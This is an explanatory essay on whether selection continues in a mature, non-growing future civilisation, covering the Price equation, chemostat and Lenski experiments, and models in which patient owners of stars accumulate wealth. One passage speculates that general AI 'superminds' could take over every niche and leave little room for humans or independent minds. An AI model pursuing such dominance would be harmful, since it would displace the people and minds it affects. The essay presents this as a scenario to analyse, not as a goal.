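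Technology matters more than growth for the remaining two. Many human values exist to deter cheating and deception. If advanced minds could read one another's thoughts, they might cooperate better than people ever have, but they would have little use for trust or indignation. People also follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. Minds that could do so might follow no rules and instead keep calculating when to cheat, even if they always decided to wait. Physical limits might preserve some rules, since calculation uses energy and agents at subsistence have none to spare.

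The kind of cooperation that survives also matters. Another reader of the talk distinguished caring about a friend from habitually helping because it usually benefits the helper. People quickly drop such a habit when it stops benefiting them, so if competition preserved only the habit, allies would turn on each other as soon as circumstances changed.

### What a locust world might contain

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked what would be left in the worst case, a universe where selection kept favouring locust values, which prize growth and consumption for their own sake. He thinks people underrate such a universe. Locusts would have to build spacecraft, outwit rivals and solve new problems, so they would be intelligent and would keep learning. A questioner suggested that one clever mind could release a mindless blight in every galaxy. Carlsmith granted this was possible, but thought a blight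 would struggle against rivals that could think.

Consciousness might come with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and its surroundings, in which case locusts would have plenty of it. He is less hopeful about pleasure, though it may be connected to getting what one wants. Competition might also produce beauty, as selection for speed did in the gazelle, but missiles and factories serve their functions well without being very beautiful. A locust world might at least be a varied, changing ecosystem, which many would prefer to a universe filled with copies of one thing, whether paper clips or identical happy minds.

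These hopes all depend on two things continuing to go together, but strong pressure for one can separate it from the other. Sweetness was a good sign of nourishing food until manufacturers began adding sugar to food that wasn't nourishing. Consciousness and competitive success may go together in animals but separate under much stronger selection. Carlsmith leaves the question open, but he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that nobody should therefore simply let it happen.

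Variety is also less reassuring than it sounds, since even parasites add to the diversity of a forest. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that corporations have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, yet nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and a world containing only corporations would be dead. An economy could have millions of specialised occupations without anyone in it enjoying anything.

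Cooperation among the strong also doesn't have to include the weak. People cooperate with one another on a vast scale, and they also run factory farms. Millidge's mechanism explains this, because it rewards kindness towards those who can return a favour or punish an injury. Chickens can do neither, and people might be in the same position in a world of much more capable minds.

### Whether separate minds would survive

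Millidge returned to the subject in September 2026 and was less hopeful. He starts with a simple model in which a type's share of the population is proportional to e^(βS), where S measures how well the type does and β measures the strength of selection. If one type scores 1 and another 0.9, the better type is about 2.7 times as common when β is 10, and about 22,000 times as common when β is 100. As selection grows stronger, variety survives only in traits that don't affect success. A little slack allows somewhat more variety. The range of variation in a trait grows with the square root of the slack, so four times the slack allows twice the range.

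Frequency-dependent selection changes this, because S then depends on which other agents are present. If fishers and farmers multiplied or died off faster in response to their incomes, the island would normally return to its 600–400 split sooner after a disturbance. Stronger selection can therefore protect a mixture, though Millidge notes that it can also lead to endless cycles or chaos.

He worries that one trait, most obviously intelligence, might always win. People can't outrun tigers, but they can build cars and guns. If a more intelligent mind can do everything a less intelligent one can, and more, it could displace the other from any niche. In Shulman's race, the strategy-stealing assumption allowed agents with many different aims to keep up, provided they were equally capable. When minds are unequal, the same assumption implies that the most capable can take over every specialist's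 work.

Millidge doesn't think this is certain. Extra intelligence might eventually require more resources than it brings in, and a strategy may work only for someone in the right position. A person could copy everything a president does and still not be president, and the holder of a star may have a similar advantage. But he has given up his earlier forecast that AI would become more specialised, because large general systems have become more dominant.

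The winner might be internally varied. Millidge imagines "superminds" containing huge numbers of specialised minds, much as a body contains nerve and liver cells. There might be several of them. In his talk, he suggested that human empires stop growing partly because generals and tax collectors serve themselves, whereas an AI could send out copies of itself and stay in close contact with them. Each supermind could contain more variety than today's economy, but its parts could not own anything, choose their own goals or leave.

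He therefore asks whether any part would have sovereignty, meaning some feature of itself that the supermind could not change. He sees three ways sovereignty could last. Independent minds might do something useful that a supermind could not reproduce internally, such as exploring ideas it would never have tried. Selection might be weak enough for them to survive anyway. Or people might build AIs that value individuality, provided there was enough slack for that value to persist. The last two depend on slack, which his talk had treated mainly as a source of drift. He also thinks it very unlikely that strong selection would leave room for humans, who would be far less efficient than mature AIs.

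Distance would protect some minds, because a supermind that could contact a colony only once in a million years would have little control over what the colony became. But signals can cross the solar system in hours, and empires in the age of sail held together with message delays of months. Even permanent separation might not produce real independence. If a supermind could build colonists that never departed from its values, galaxies that had lost all contact would still contain versions of the same mind, differing mainly in their experiences.

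## Does selection stop when a population stops growing?

Millidge's formula includes a number for the strength of selection without specifying what determines it. On the island of a hundred estates, selection continued although nothing was growing. Population geneticist George Price's 1970 equation shows why and gives the strength of that selection.

### The Price equation

Give each member of a population a number z for some trait, and call its fitness w the number of copies it leaves in the next period. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts the individual itself as one of these copies if it survives. In the form that appears in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, the equation is:

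w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- w̄ is average fitness, the factor by which the population grows. It is 2 if the population doubles and 1 if it stays the same size.
- Δz̄ is the change in the average of the trait.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.
- E(w Δz) is the average difference between copies and their originals, with each original weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

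The covariance is the effect of selection. *Price's equation made clear* uses "transmission" for everything else, such as mutation or children who ignore their parents' teaching.

On the island, families that save buy ten estates from families that spend. Let z be 1 for a saver's estate and 0 for a spender's. Savers go from 50 estates to 60, so their fitness, w, is 1.2. Spenders go from 50 to 40, so theirs is 0.8, and average fitness is 1. The covariance of w and z is the average of w times z, which is 0.6, minus the product of their averages, which is 0.5. The result, 0.1, equals the rise in the savers' share from 50 to 60 per cent.

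If new land had also let every family double its holdings, the fitnesses would have been 2.4 and 1.6. The covariance would have been 0.2 and average fitness 2, so their ratio would still have been 0.1. Growth that is equal for every family multiplies the covariance and average fitness by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

Transmission can also undo the effect of selection. If ten of the savers' sixty estates passed to heirs who preferred to spend, the second term would be −0.1, and the island would end the century with the same share of savers as it had at the start.

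If average fitness is 1, every family may have a fitness of exactly 1, or some may have 1.2 and others 0.8. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines fitness as births minus deaths plus one. If nobody is born and nobody dies, everyone's fitness is therefore 1, the covariance is zero, and selection has no effect. The same is true of estates if none changes hands. Owners might still change their minds about saving, but that would count as transmission rather than selection.

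### From 1 per cent to 99 per cent

The same reasoning shows how quickly one type replaces another. Suppose each A leaves 1 + s copies for every copy a B leaves, so that s is A's relative advantage, and let p be A's share of the population. If the total is fixed, the average must be one copy each, so each A leaves (1 + s)/(1 + ps) copies and each B leaves 1/(1 + ps).

The ratio of As to Bs therefore grows by a factor of 1 + s in every generation. For As to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s) generations, or about 9.2/s when s is small. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it takes about 920 generations.

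Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recommend tracking the logarithm of this ratio when microbes compete, because it usually follows a nearly straight line over time. For the same reason, starting out very rare is less of a disadvantage than it might seem. A type with a 1 per cent advantage that starts at one in a billion reaches 1 per cent of the population in about 1,600 generations, if it survives the first few.

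For the owners of stars, a generation is the typical time it takes a holding to pass to a new holder. The table shows how long a type would take to go from 1 to 99 per cent.

| Advantage per generation | Generations | If a generation lasts 30 years | If it lasts a million years | If it lasts a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 | 28,000 years | 920 million years | 920 billion years |
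| 0.01% | 92,000 | 2.8 million years | 92 billion years | 92 trillion years |
| 0.0001% | 9.2 million | 280 million years | 9.2 trillion years | 9.2 quadrillion years |

Ord expects neighbouring groups of galaxies to lose contact in around 150 billion years. An advantage of one part in 10,000 would be enough to transform the population before then if holdings were passed on every million years, but even a 1 per cent advantage would be too small if they were passed on every billion years.

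The formula assumes a large population and a constant advantage. In a population of a hundred owners, 1 per cent is a single owner, and one piece of bad luck could eliminate that owner. The advantage may also shrink as a type becomes common, as it did for the fishers and farmers.

### How fitness can rise while numbers stand still

In *The stagnation paradox*, Kokko (2021) explains why selection for fitter types doesn't make average fitness rise and the population grow ever faster. She imagines a million bacteria of an ancestral strain and a million of a descendant strain with a 70 per cent advantage, in an environment that can hold only two million. After they compete for a while, there are 1,259,260 descendants and 740,740 ancestors. Eventually only descendants are left, and each then leaves one copy on average, just as each ancestor did before the descendants appeared, so the 70 per cent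 advantage is no longer visible.

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher offered an explanation for how selection can continue after a population stops growing. His "fundamental theorem" holds that natural selection raises average fitness, and he added that the environment usually deteriorates at the same time. He counted other organisms as part of the environment, along with climate and food supply. Each bacterium's environment therefore gets worse as the other bacteria get better at taking what it needs.

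Kokko sets this out as a sum. Write W for the fitness of the ancestors and W′ for that of the descendants, and let E be a world full of ancestors and E′ a world full of descendants. Then:

(W′ in E′ − W in E) = (W′ in E − W in E) + (W′ in E′ − W′ in E)

In a population made up entirely of its own type, an individual leaves one copy of itself, whether it is an ancestor or a descendant. A descendant that is still rare among ancestors leaves 1.7. As descendants replace ancestors, selection therefore raises mean fitness by 0.7, but the deterioration of their environment lowers it by 0.7, so the net change is zero. Fisher's theorem concerns only the increase. The descendants cause the deterioration themselves by becoming common.

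Competition can even leave the population worse off. In Kokko's example of a forest, each tree gains by growing taller than its neighbours. Once they have all grown taller, the forest gets no more sunlight than before, but the trees have built trunks with energy that a low mat of plants could have used to make seeds. Farmers have increased yields by breeding shorter crops, although no individual plant would gain by growing shorter. Selection can produce this kind of loss, which Carlsmith calls negative-sum dynamics, long after a population has stopped growing.

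In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen extended the argument from types within a species to whole species. He had noticed in the fossil record that long-established groups of animals seemed about as likely to die out as new ones. He explained this by proposing that species share a limited supply of energy, so when one improves, the rest must improve too or lose ground. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. Palaeontologists have disputed how well the fossils fit this pattern of extinction, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

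The Red Queen's race depends on new improvements, which might run short. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes the arms race between cheetahs and their prey, in which each gain in speed on one side favours more speed on the other. It then cites evidence from programs that learn by playing two-player zero-sum games. As the players become more skilled, the strategies still worth using shrink to a small set, each of which beats some of the others and loses to the rest. The players may keep switching between these strategies, but they stop finding new ones. In a mature steady state, where nobody is inventing anything, competition could cycle like this for a very long time.

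### What selection favours in a full world

Ecologists have long thought that crowding changes which traits selection favours. They usually start with the equation dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the size of a population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the carrying capacity. Suppose a fast type has an r of 100 per cent a year and can grow until the total population reaches 800, and a slow type has an r of 10 per cent a year but can grow until the total reaches 1,000. When the total is only 100, the fast type grows by 88 per cent a year and the slow type by 9 per cent. At 800, the fast type stops growing but the slow type still grows by 2 per cent a year, so the slow type eventually takes over.

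Biologists call selection for fast growth in uncrowded conditions r-selection, and selection for success in crowded ones K-selection. In the textbook version, K-selected species have few offspring and invest heavily in each. In *Sustainability* (2007), Dutil and Dumas apply this to civilisations and conclude that those that last are likely to be complex, very efficient and slow to grow.

The r/K scheme would be reassuring about a mature steady state, but biologists now treat it as a rough guide at best. The traits it groups together often don't occur together. An oak, for example, lives for centuries but also sheds thousands of acorns in a good year. The scheme also has a deeper problem, which Kokko credits Mylius and Diekmann with solving in 1995. They showed that what selection favours in a full world depends on how crowding harms the individuals in it.

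Suppose two types each breed once and then die. One has two offspring at age one, and the other has three at age ten. In an empty world the early breeders win easily because they double every year. If crowding kills only newborns, half of them die once early breeders have filled the world. Each early breeder then has one surviving child on average and each late breeder has 1.5, so the late breeders take over. If crowding instead kills individuals of every age at the same rate, few late breeders live to ten, and the early breeders remain dominant.

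Whether selection favours patience in a full world depends on what scarcity threatens. If scarcity made it hard to start new colonies or new minds but did not threaten existing ones, selection would favour agents that waited to reproduce and did it well. If it threatened new and existing ones equally all the time, selection would favour agents that copied themselves as soon as they could.

The ecologist David Tilman avoided some of these difficulties by asking how much of a resource each type needs. He used R* for the resource level at which a type can just maintain its population. The type with the lowest R* excludes the others. The species that needed 2 units of a nutrient excluded the one that needed 3, and people who could raise enough children on an income of 8 excluded those who needed 10.

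Tilman's rule is easiest to see in a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh nutrients flow at a steady rate while the same volume of liquid, with the cells in it, flows out. Cells can stay in the vessel only if they divide as fast as the outflow removes them. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* explains that the type that can divide this fast at the lowest nutrient concentration wins. In a standard model of microbes, the growth rate is μs/(s + K), where s is the nutrient concentration, μ is the type's maximum growth rate, and K is the concentration at which it grows at half that rate. If the flow replaces a fraction D of the vessel's contents each hour, setting growth equal to D gives this lowest concentration, R* = KD/(μ − D).

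Suppose a fast type has μ = 1 and K = 4, and a thrifty type has μ = 0.5 and K = 1.

| Outflow per hour (D) | R* of the fast type | R* of the thrifty type | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.002 | Thrifty |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.25 | Thrifty |
| 40% | 2.7 | 4.0 | Fast |

The number of cells is constant in every row, but the rate of turnover determines which type wins and how soon. Once the thrifty type is established, the fast type's numbers halve every 17 hours at an outflow of 10 per cent and every 58 days at 0.1 per cent. Turnover has a similar effect in *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021), which models four kinds of self-copying molecule in a vessel of this sort. As the flow speeds up, the kinds disappear one at a time, starting with the slowest to copy itself.

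Very slow turnover in a mature steady state would suggest that any remaining selection is weak and favours thrift over speed. That inference assumes that everyone depends on one shared pool of resources, which isn't true of owners with separate stars unless one can take from another.

### Evolution at constant density

Chemostats also let biologists test whether populations keep evolving when their density hardly changes. For *Molecular Specificity, Convergence and Constraint Shape Adaptive Evolution in Nutrient-Poor Environments* (2014), Hong and Gresham kept populations of about ten billion yeast cells in chemostats with very little nitrogen for 250 generations, or about two months. The cells had to double every 5.8 hours to avoid being washed out. Each population began with a single strain, so any differences had to arise by mutation.

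When the researchers made evolved cells compete against the ancestral strain, the evolved cells were typically more than 10 per cent fitter. Cells that had lived on ammonium had gained around 25 per cent, and cells that had lived on urea more than 80 per cent. Many had acquired extra copies of the genes for the proteins that bring nitrogen into the cell. Tilman's rule predicts this, since a cell that is better at collecting nitrogen can live on less of it. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* notes that long periods in a chemostat often have this effect. Most of the evolved cells did no better than their ancestors when nitrogen was plentiful, and some did slightly worse.

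In *Fluctuating Environments Maintain Genetic Diversity through Neutral Fitness Effects and Balancing Selection*, Abdul-Rahman, Tranchina and Gresham (2021) mixed about 4,000 types of yeast, each lacking a different gene, and grew them in chemostats for only about 40 generations, which left little time for new mutations to matter. In constant conditions, a few types quickly came to dominate. When the researchers switched the scarce nutrient between carbon and nitrogen every 30 hours, much more of the variety survived, because no type did extremely well in both.

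The researchers' mathematical model of constant conditions gives some support to Assadi's suggestion that selection could end once the world stopped changing. In the model, the mix of cells keeps shifting until all the remaining cells grow at the same rate. The population is then slightly larger than at the start and the nutrient is slightly scarcer. Without new mutations, there are no differences in growth rate left for selection to act on.

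A chemostat is a good model of a fixed income shared by a fixed number of consumers, but not of secure ownership, because the pump constantly removes cells at random. Every lineage has to keep growing to survive, even though the population as a whole doesn't grow. Chemostat experiments are also usually short. In *Adaption to glucose limitation is modulated by the pleotropic regulator CcpA*, the bacteria grew for up to 1,350 generations, and the same change in one protein spread through population after population. That was long enough to find an obvious improvement, but not to show whether improvements run out.

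### Lenski's twelve populations

The longest test of whether selection stops when a population stops growing began on 24 February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski filled twelve flasks with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues describe the routine in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). Every day a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a small, fixed amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until they use up the glucose, then stop growing until the next transfer. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The bacteria survive freezing, so the researchers can later thaw a population and have it compete against its ancestors or descendants.

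Many biologists would have expected the bacteria to run out of ways to improve in such simple and unchanging conditions. To see whether they had, Lenski's group compared two curves fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

- w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. On this curve, fitness levels off and can never exceed about 1.70.
- w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095, a power law. On this curve, gains get smaller and smaller but never stop.

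They then ran more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Over those 20,000 generations, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent and the power law a gain of 3.9 per cent. The actual gain was 5.1 per cent, and average fitness rose in each of the nine populations they could test. (The other three had changed too much for the standard method to work.)

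According to the power law, fitness is about 1.46 after 10,000 generations, 1.70 after 50,000 and 2.25 after a million, which would take about 400 years. No finite experiment can prove that there is no ceiling, and the power law's predictions were a little too low. But the trend seems to be real. Fink and Manhart reanalysed earlier competition data from the experiment and found that the trend holds whether fitness is measured per generation or per day, although which populations are fittest depends on the measure.

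Rising fitness has not made the bacteria more numerous. Kokko points out that when evolved bacteria and their ancestors grow in separate flasks, the evolved ones produce fewer but larger cells. They outnumber their ancestors only when the two share a flask.

The experiment is still running. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that it restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at generation 82,000, and had passed 82,500 by late November. Alexa Morton, the laboratory's manager, describes on the same website how one type replaced another not long before the restart, in a population that normally forms white colonies on a test plate. At generation 80,000, one colony was red and about a hundred were white. At 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all 54 were. The mutation that turns colonies red doesn't affect fitness in the flasks, so it presumably spread along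 with another mutation that does.

A rise from 1 per cent to a half in 500 generations implies an advantage of about 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the red bacteria should have taken another 500 generations to reach 99 per cent, but they seem to have got there sooner. Colony counts are imprecise, but the advantage may also have changed as the red bacteria became more common. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* found that the benefits of several early mutations from the experiment depend on how common they are, so 9.2/s is only an approximation even in these simple flasks.

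Lenski's populations resemble a mature steady state in some ways. The food supply is fixed, conditions are the same every day, and each population ends the day at roughly the size it reached the day before. But within each day, their growth more closely resembles Hanson's frontier. The bacteria enter an almost empty flask and divide until the glucose runs out, which rewards fast growth far more than a permanently full environment would. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (2019) shows that serial dilution becomes equivalent to a chemostat if the daily ration is small enough, since frequent tiny rations amount to a steady supply. Lenski's ration allows a hundredfold increase, which is far too large for that equivalence to hold. The chemostat results therefore matter because they show that populations also adapt without the daily boom.

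The other difference is the supply of mutations. Bacteria make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and several of Lenski's populations have evolved a higher mutation rate, which gave them larger gains. Helpful mutations become rarer as a population adapts (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025, *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*). They have still kept appearing in Lenski's flasks for more than 60,000 generations. Agents that could copy themselves without error might have no supply of mutations.

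### The starving flask and the freezer

In both kinds of experiment, an experimenter adds food and removes cells. Biologists have also left bacteria in a flask without adding more food. Most of the bacteria die within two to five days of running out of food, according to *A Mutant RNA Polymerase Activates the General Stress Response*, but a small number of survivors can persist for at least five years. Their numbers hardly change, but new variants better suited to these conditions repeatedly replace the old ones, and bacteria from an old culture will outcompete bacteria from a younger one.

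*Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase* explains that when microbes starve, many cells become dormant, while others die or keep dividing slowly on what they can scavenge from dying neighbours. Cells are therefore steadily replaced even while the total stays constant. Ratib, Seidl and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in Long-Term Stationary-Phase Batch Culture*, followed *E. coli* in such conditions for 1,200 days and found that it split into divergent lineages. This experiment is the closest of those discussed here to a civilisation living on a finite store of energy, although the bacteria have no property and cannot stop their neighbours from eating what is left.

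Lenski's bacterial populations have also gone through a period without growth or turnover. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* reports that the pandemic halted the daily transfers in March 2020. The populations stayed in the freezer for six months, and then the experiment resumed where it had left off.

Neither the starving bacteria nor the frozen ones were increasing in number. Only the starving ones evolved, because some of them kept replacing others and passing on the differences that had helped them. In biology, turnover usually comes from births and deaths, but owners who live for billions of years could also lose property through accidents, bad investments or sales.

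## Would long-lived owners keep what they hold?

Secure ownership, in which nobody can profit by dispossessing an owner, could still leave room for selection among owners, even if it lasted throughout a mature steady state, whatever enforced it. An owner could sell a star, borrow against it or use up its fuel, and its neighbours could outnumber it. Selection could not act on owners if their holdings were as inert as Lenski's frozen bacteria.

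### Rich and outnumbered

Hanson expects average income to fall to subsistence because some people will always inherit a desire for large families. In a September 2009 Econlib post, *Good News About Subsistence*, Bryan Caplan accepted this argument about the average, at least for flesh-and-blood people, but denied that any particular family has to share in the decline. Parents can have few children and put the money they save into a trust that owns land, capital or other assets that gain value as population grows. If the family always replaces itself, other people will increasingly outnumber its descendants, but it won't die out.

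Suppose wages and rent each make up half of all income, and four times as many workers on the same land produce twice as much. At first everyone has an equal plot and receives 10 units in wages and 10 in rent. Then every family but one quadruples in size and divides its land among its heirs. Wages fall to 5 units and the rent on an original plot rises to 20. Members of the family that did not grow now receive 25 units each, up from 20, while everyone else receives 10.

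Caplan also thought that "subsistence" sounded worse than it was, because art, science and entertainment might be very cheap compared with children. Anyone willing to have one child fewer could then buy a great deal of fun. In his view, our descendants would care more about children than we do, rather than being forced into drudgery. Minds on computers would gain less from this trade, since giving up a copy frees only the energy that copy would have used.

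Tim Tyler, one of Caplan's readers, objected that the plan needs a population that grows exponentially, which space cannot support. He was right that a family can't become ever more outnumbered in a full world. But this helps the family, because once the population stops growing, a family that exactly replaces itself keeps a constant share of it. The family can no longer do this with fewer children than average, since the average in a constant population is replacement.

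Another reader expected the majority to call the family's wealth unfair and redistribute it. Assuming secure ownership rules this out, but redistribution may be the greatest danger to Caplan's plan, because a majority that could not profit from invading a rich minority might still vote to take its wealth.

### Shares of population and shares of resources

If the small family began as one-thousandth of the population, it ends up as about one four-thousandth, but it still owns one-thousandth of the land. A type's share of the population can therefore fall while its share of the land stays the same, and the views about competition depend on different measures.

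Hanson's prediction is about the typical mind, so it depends on shares of population, whereas MacAskill's view depends mainly on shares of resources. If owners with few descendants keep 90 per cent of the stars, their values determine what happens to those stars, however many minds live around the rest.

Those who expect variety and cooperation to last also need to look mainly at resources, because a type without resources has little to trade. But population matters wherever people decide by vote. Goldstein and Salib expect democratic institutions to settle conflicts between groups, and if each mind had one vote, a lineage could gain power just by copying itself.

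### Agents that need not multiply

The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa questions whether advanced agents would multiply at all. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024), he blames much of the waste and conflict among living things on "exponential self-replication", in which nearly identical individuals make more of themselves and each looks after its own interests. Species on Earth can hardly avoid this, because their genetic information is stored in living bodies and they can preserve it only by keeping many individuals alive.

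Digital agents could store a design as data and run it only when there was work to do. They could also lie dormant for long periods and then restart. A society that needed a new worker could build one for the task from a shared library of designs, and the worker need not resemble whoever ordered it. Yamakawa imagines a society that keeps only as many individuals active as it needs and allocates resources to them according to common goals.

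A family that wants its values to survive needs descendants, but an owner that can store itself safely needs only a backup, so it can last without multiplying. Even so, not every owner would necessarily choose restraint. Thrifty organisms on Earth lose to greedy rivals, as the paper acknowledges, and thrifty digital owners could too if others ignored the common goals. A society that could hold all its members to those goals would be close to having a single ruler.

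Secure ownership makes the proposal more plausible for many independent owners, because each could run its own stars this way without losing any to neighbours that multiplied.

### How patient owners get rich

Shares of resources can also change without any births, deaths or theft, because some owners save more than others. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the weight someone gives to well-being in the next period compared with the same well-being now. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 values well-being 1 per cent less for each period of delay.

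In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience would divide society into two classes. As Hayashi explains, at a constant interest rate some households' wealth would grow without limit, while the others' would shrink to nothing or to subsistence. If the interest rate falls as capital accumulates, all but the most patient household end up in the poor class.

A household adds to its savings if its discount factor, multiplied by one plus the interest rate, is greater than 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, it saves whenever the interest rate is above about 1.01 per cent, and with 0.98 it needs more than about 2.04 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the patient household saves and the impatient one draws down its savings. As savings accumulate, the interest rate falls until it reaches 1.01 per cent. The patient household then keeps its wealth constant, but the impatient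 one keeps spending until it has none left.

Robert Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) showed formally that the most patient household eventually owns all the capital. The other households still have wages to live on, because in this model they can't borrow against future wages. A star is also capital, but its owner might have no wages to fall back on, since there might be no demand for their labour.

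The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the result to uncertain worlds in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assumed a limit on total resources and complete markets, in which people can trade claims on income for every date and every possible circumstance. Under these conditions, which owners survive in the long run depends only on their patience and beliefs, not on their attitude to risk. "Survive" here refers to consumption, so an owner that fails to survive may still exist but has almost nothing to spend.

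The calculation is simple if owners have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. If two owners have the same beliefs, then after t periods

c₁/c₂ = (starting ratio) × (β₁/β₂)^t

where c₁ and c₂ are their consumption and β₁ and β₂ their discount factors. If they start with equal consumption and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the ratio after 500 periods is (0.99/0.98)^500, or about 160 to 1. This is the same compounding that turned small advantages into takeovers among bacteria, and here the patient owner's advantage is about 1 per cent per period.

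The patient owner spends a smaller part of its wealth, so it must be richer for the two to start with equal consumption. Suppose instead that each owns stars that yield 100 units per period. The impatient owner sells claims on its future output and at first consumes 133 units to the patient owner's 67. It consumes more than the patient owner for 68 periods, but after 500 periods it consumes about 2.5 units and the patient owner 197.5. The impatient owner agreed to every trade and at the beginning preferred this plan to consuming 100 units forever, though its later self or its heirs might not.

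Patient and impatient owners who live on stored energy end up with unequal stores even if they never trade. With logarithmic utility, the impatient owner uses 2 per cent of its remaining store each period and the patient owner uses 1 per cent. If they start with equal stores, the patient owner has about 160 times as much left as the impatient one after 500 periods.

A period can be any length of time. If two owners' yearly discount factors differed by only one part in a billion, a ratio of 160 to 1 would take about 5 billion years to develop. Neighbouring groups of galaxies should stay in contact far longer than that, so very small differences in patience could matter a great deal.

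Patience may also become more common over generations. Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that people differ widely in patience, that children tend to resemble their parents in it, and that patient people have more children. They argue that patient families have therefore become a larger part of the population, which would help explain why real interest rates on safe loans have been falling for millennia. If so, patience and large families can go together, though Caplan's example might suggest otherwise.

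### Why beliefs matter too

Owners who disagree about the future can bet on it, and those with worse forecasts lose wealth to those with better ones. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a "survival index":

survival index = ln β − Σ ρ ln(ρ/ρ′)

Here ρ is the true probability of an event and ρ′ is the probability the owner assigns to it. The sum over all possible events measures how far the owner's beliefs are from the truth, and it is zero if those beliefs are exactly right. An owner whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing.

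Suppose that in each period a star has a 50 per cent chance of a violent flare, and owners trade insurance against it.

| Discount factor | Believed chance of a flare | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | −0.0101 |
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.0151 |
| 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.0305 |

A patient owner whose beliefs are slightly wrong outlasts an impatient owner whose beliefs are exactly right, but a patient owner who puts the chance at 60 per cent is too far wrong to do so. If all owners are equally patient and none is exactly right, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with nearly everything.

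Learning reduces these differences. After watching the same stars for a billion years, most owners might agree about flares. But Blume and Easley find that the speed of learning still affects who survives. Among owners who update their beliefs correctly, those who start with a wider range of possibilities have more to learn and lose to those who start with a narrower range that includes the truth.

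The limit on total resources is essential to these results. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley show that in a growing economy the outcome also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Someone who expects to be much richer later, and would get little from the extra wealth, has less reason to save. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent per period, the impatient owner has logarithmic utility, and the patient owner's utility is −1/c, so that extra consumption loses its value faster. If both have accurate beliefs, the patient owner's index, adjusted for growth, is about −0.030 and the impatient owner's is −0.020, so the impatient owner wins. When growth stops, the adjustment disappears and the patient owner wins, so in this respect the end of growth strengthens selection for patience.

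### What would stop the drift

If all owners were equally patient, none would gain on the others by being more patient. The owners MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would be equally patient, because they do not care when they get their resources.

Trusts could stop it too. The founder of a colony could put its stars into a trust that let impatient heirs spend each period's output but not sell the stars or borrow against them. English landowners long used a similar device, the entail, to keep spendthrift heirs from selling family estates. A trust that held stored energy would be less effective unless it also limited how fast the heirs could use the energy.

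The contracts also have to be enforceable. An impatient owner can sell its income for the next million years only if buyers believe it will hand that income over. Owners who could defend their stars might also be able to ignore their debts, so secure ownership could make it harder to borrow. They could still sell a star and hand it over immediately, which is roughly the situation in Becker's model.

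If markets are incomplete, selection may continue without favouring accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley give an example of two equally patient investors who can buy only one asset. The asset doubles an investor's money each period, but one investor believes it triples it. The optimist therefore saves more, and the other investor has no way to bet against this mistake. After ten periods, the investor with accurate beliefs holds only about 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that wealth goes to those who save, whether out of patience or by mistake.

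New arrivals could also change the outcome. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy in which new, infinitely long-lived agents keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on conditions, either the most patient agents own all the capital or less patient ones keep some. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. But the model relies on population growth, which can't continue forever in a mature steady state.

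Patience might depend on wealth. If owners became less patient as they grew richer, the drift could end with several of them still holding large shares, but it would continue if wealth made them more patient.

### Selection by survival alone

Suppose that owners neither trade nor have descendants, but accidents are more likely to destroy some than others. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether to call the resulting change in who remains natural selection. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat 2014) uses an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Granite contains quartz, feldspar and mica. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay but the quartz survives, which is why most beaches consist of quartz grains. The mix of minerals changed because quartz lasted longer, even though no grain had offspring.

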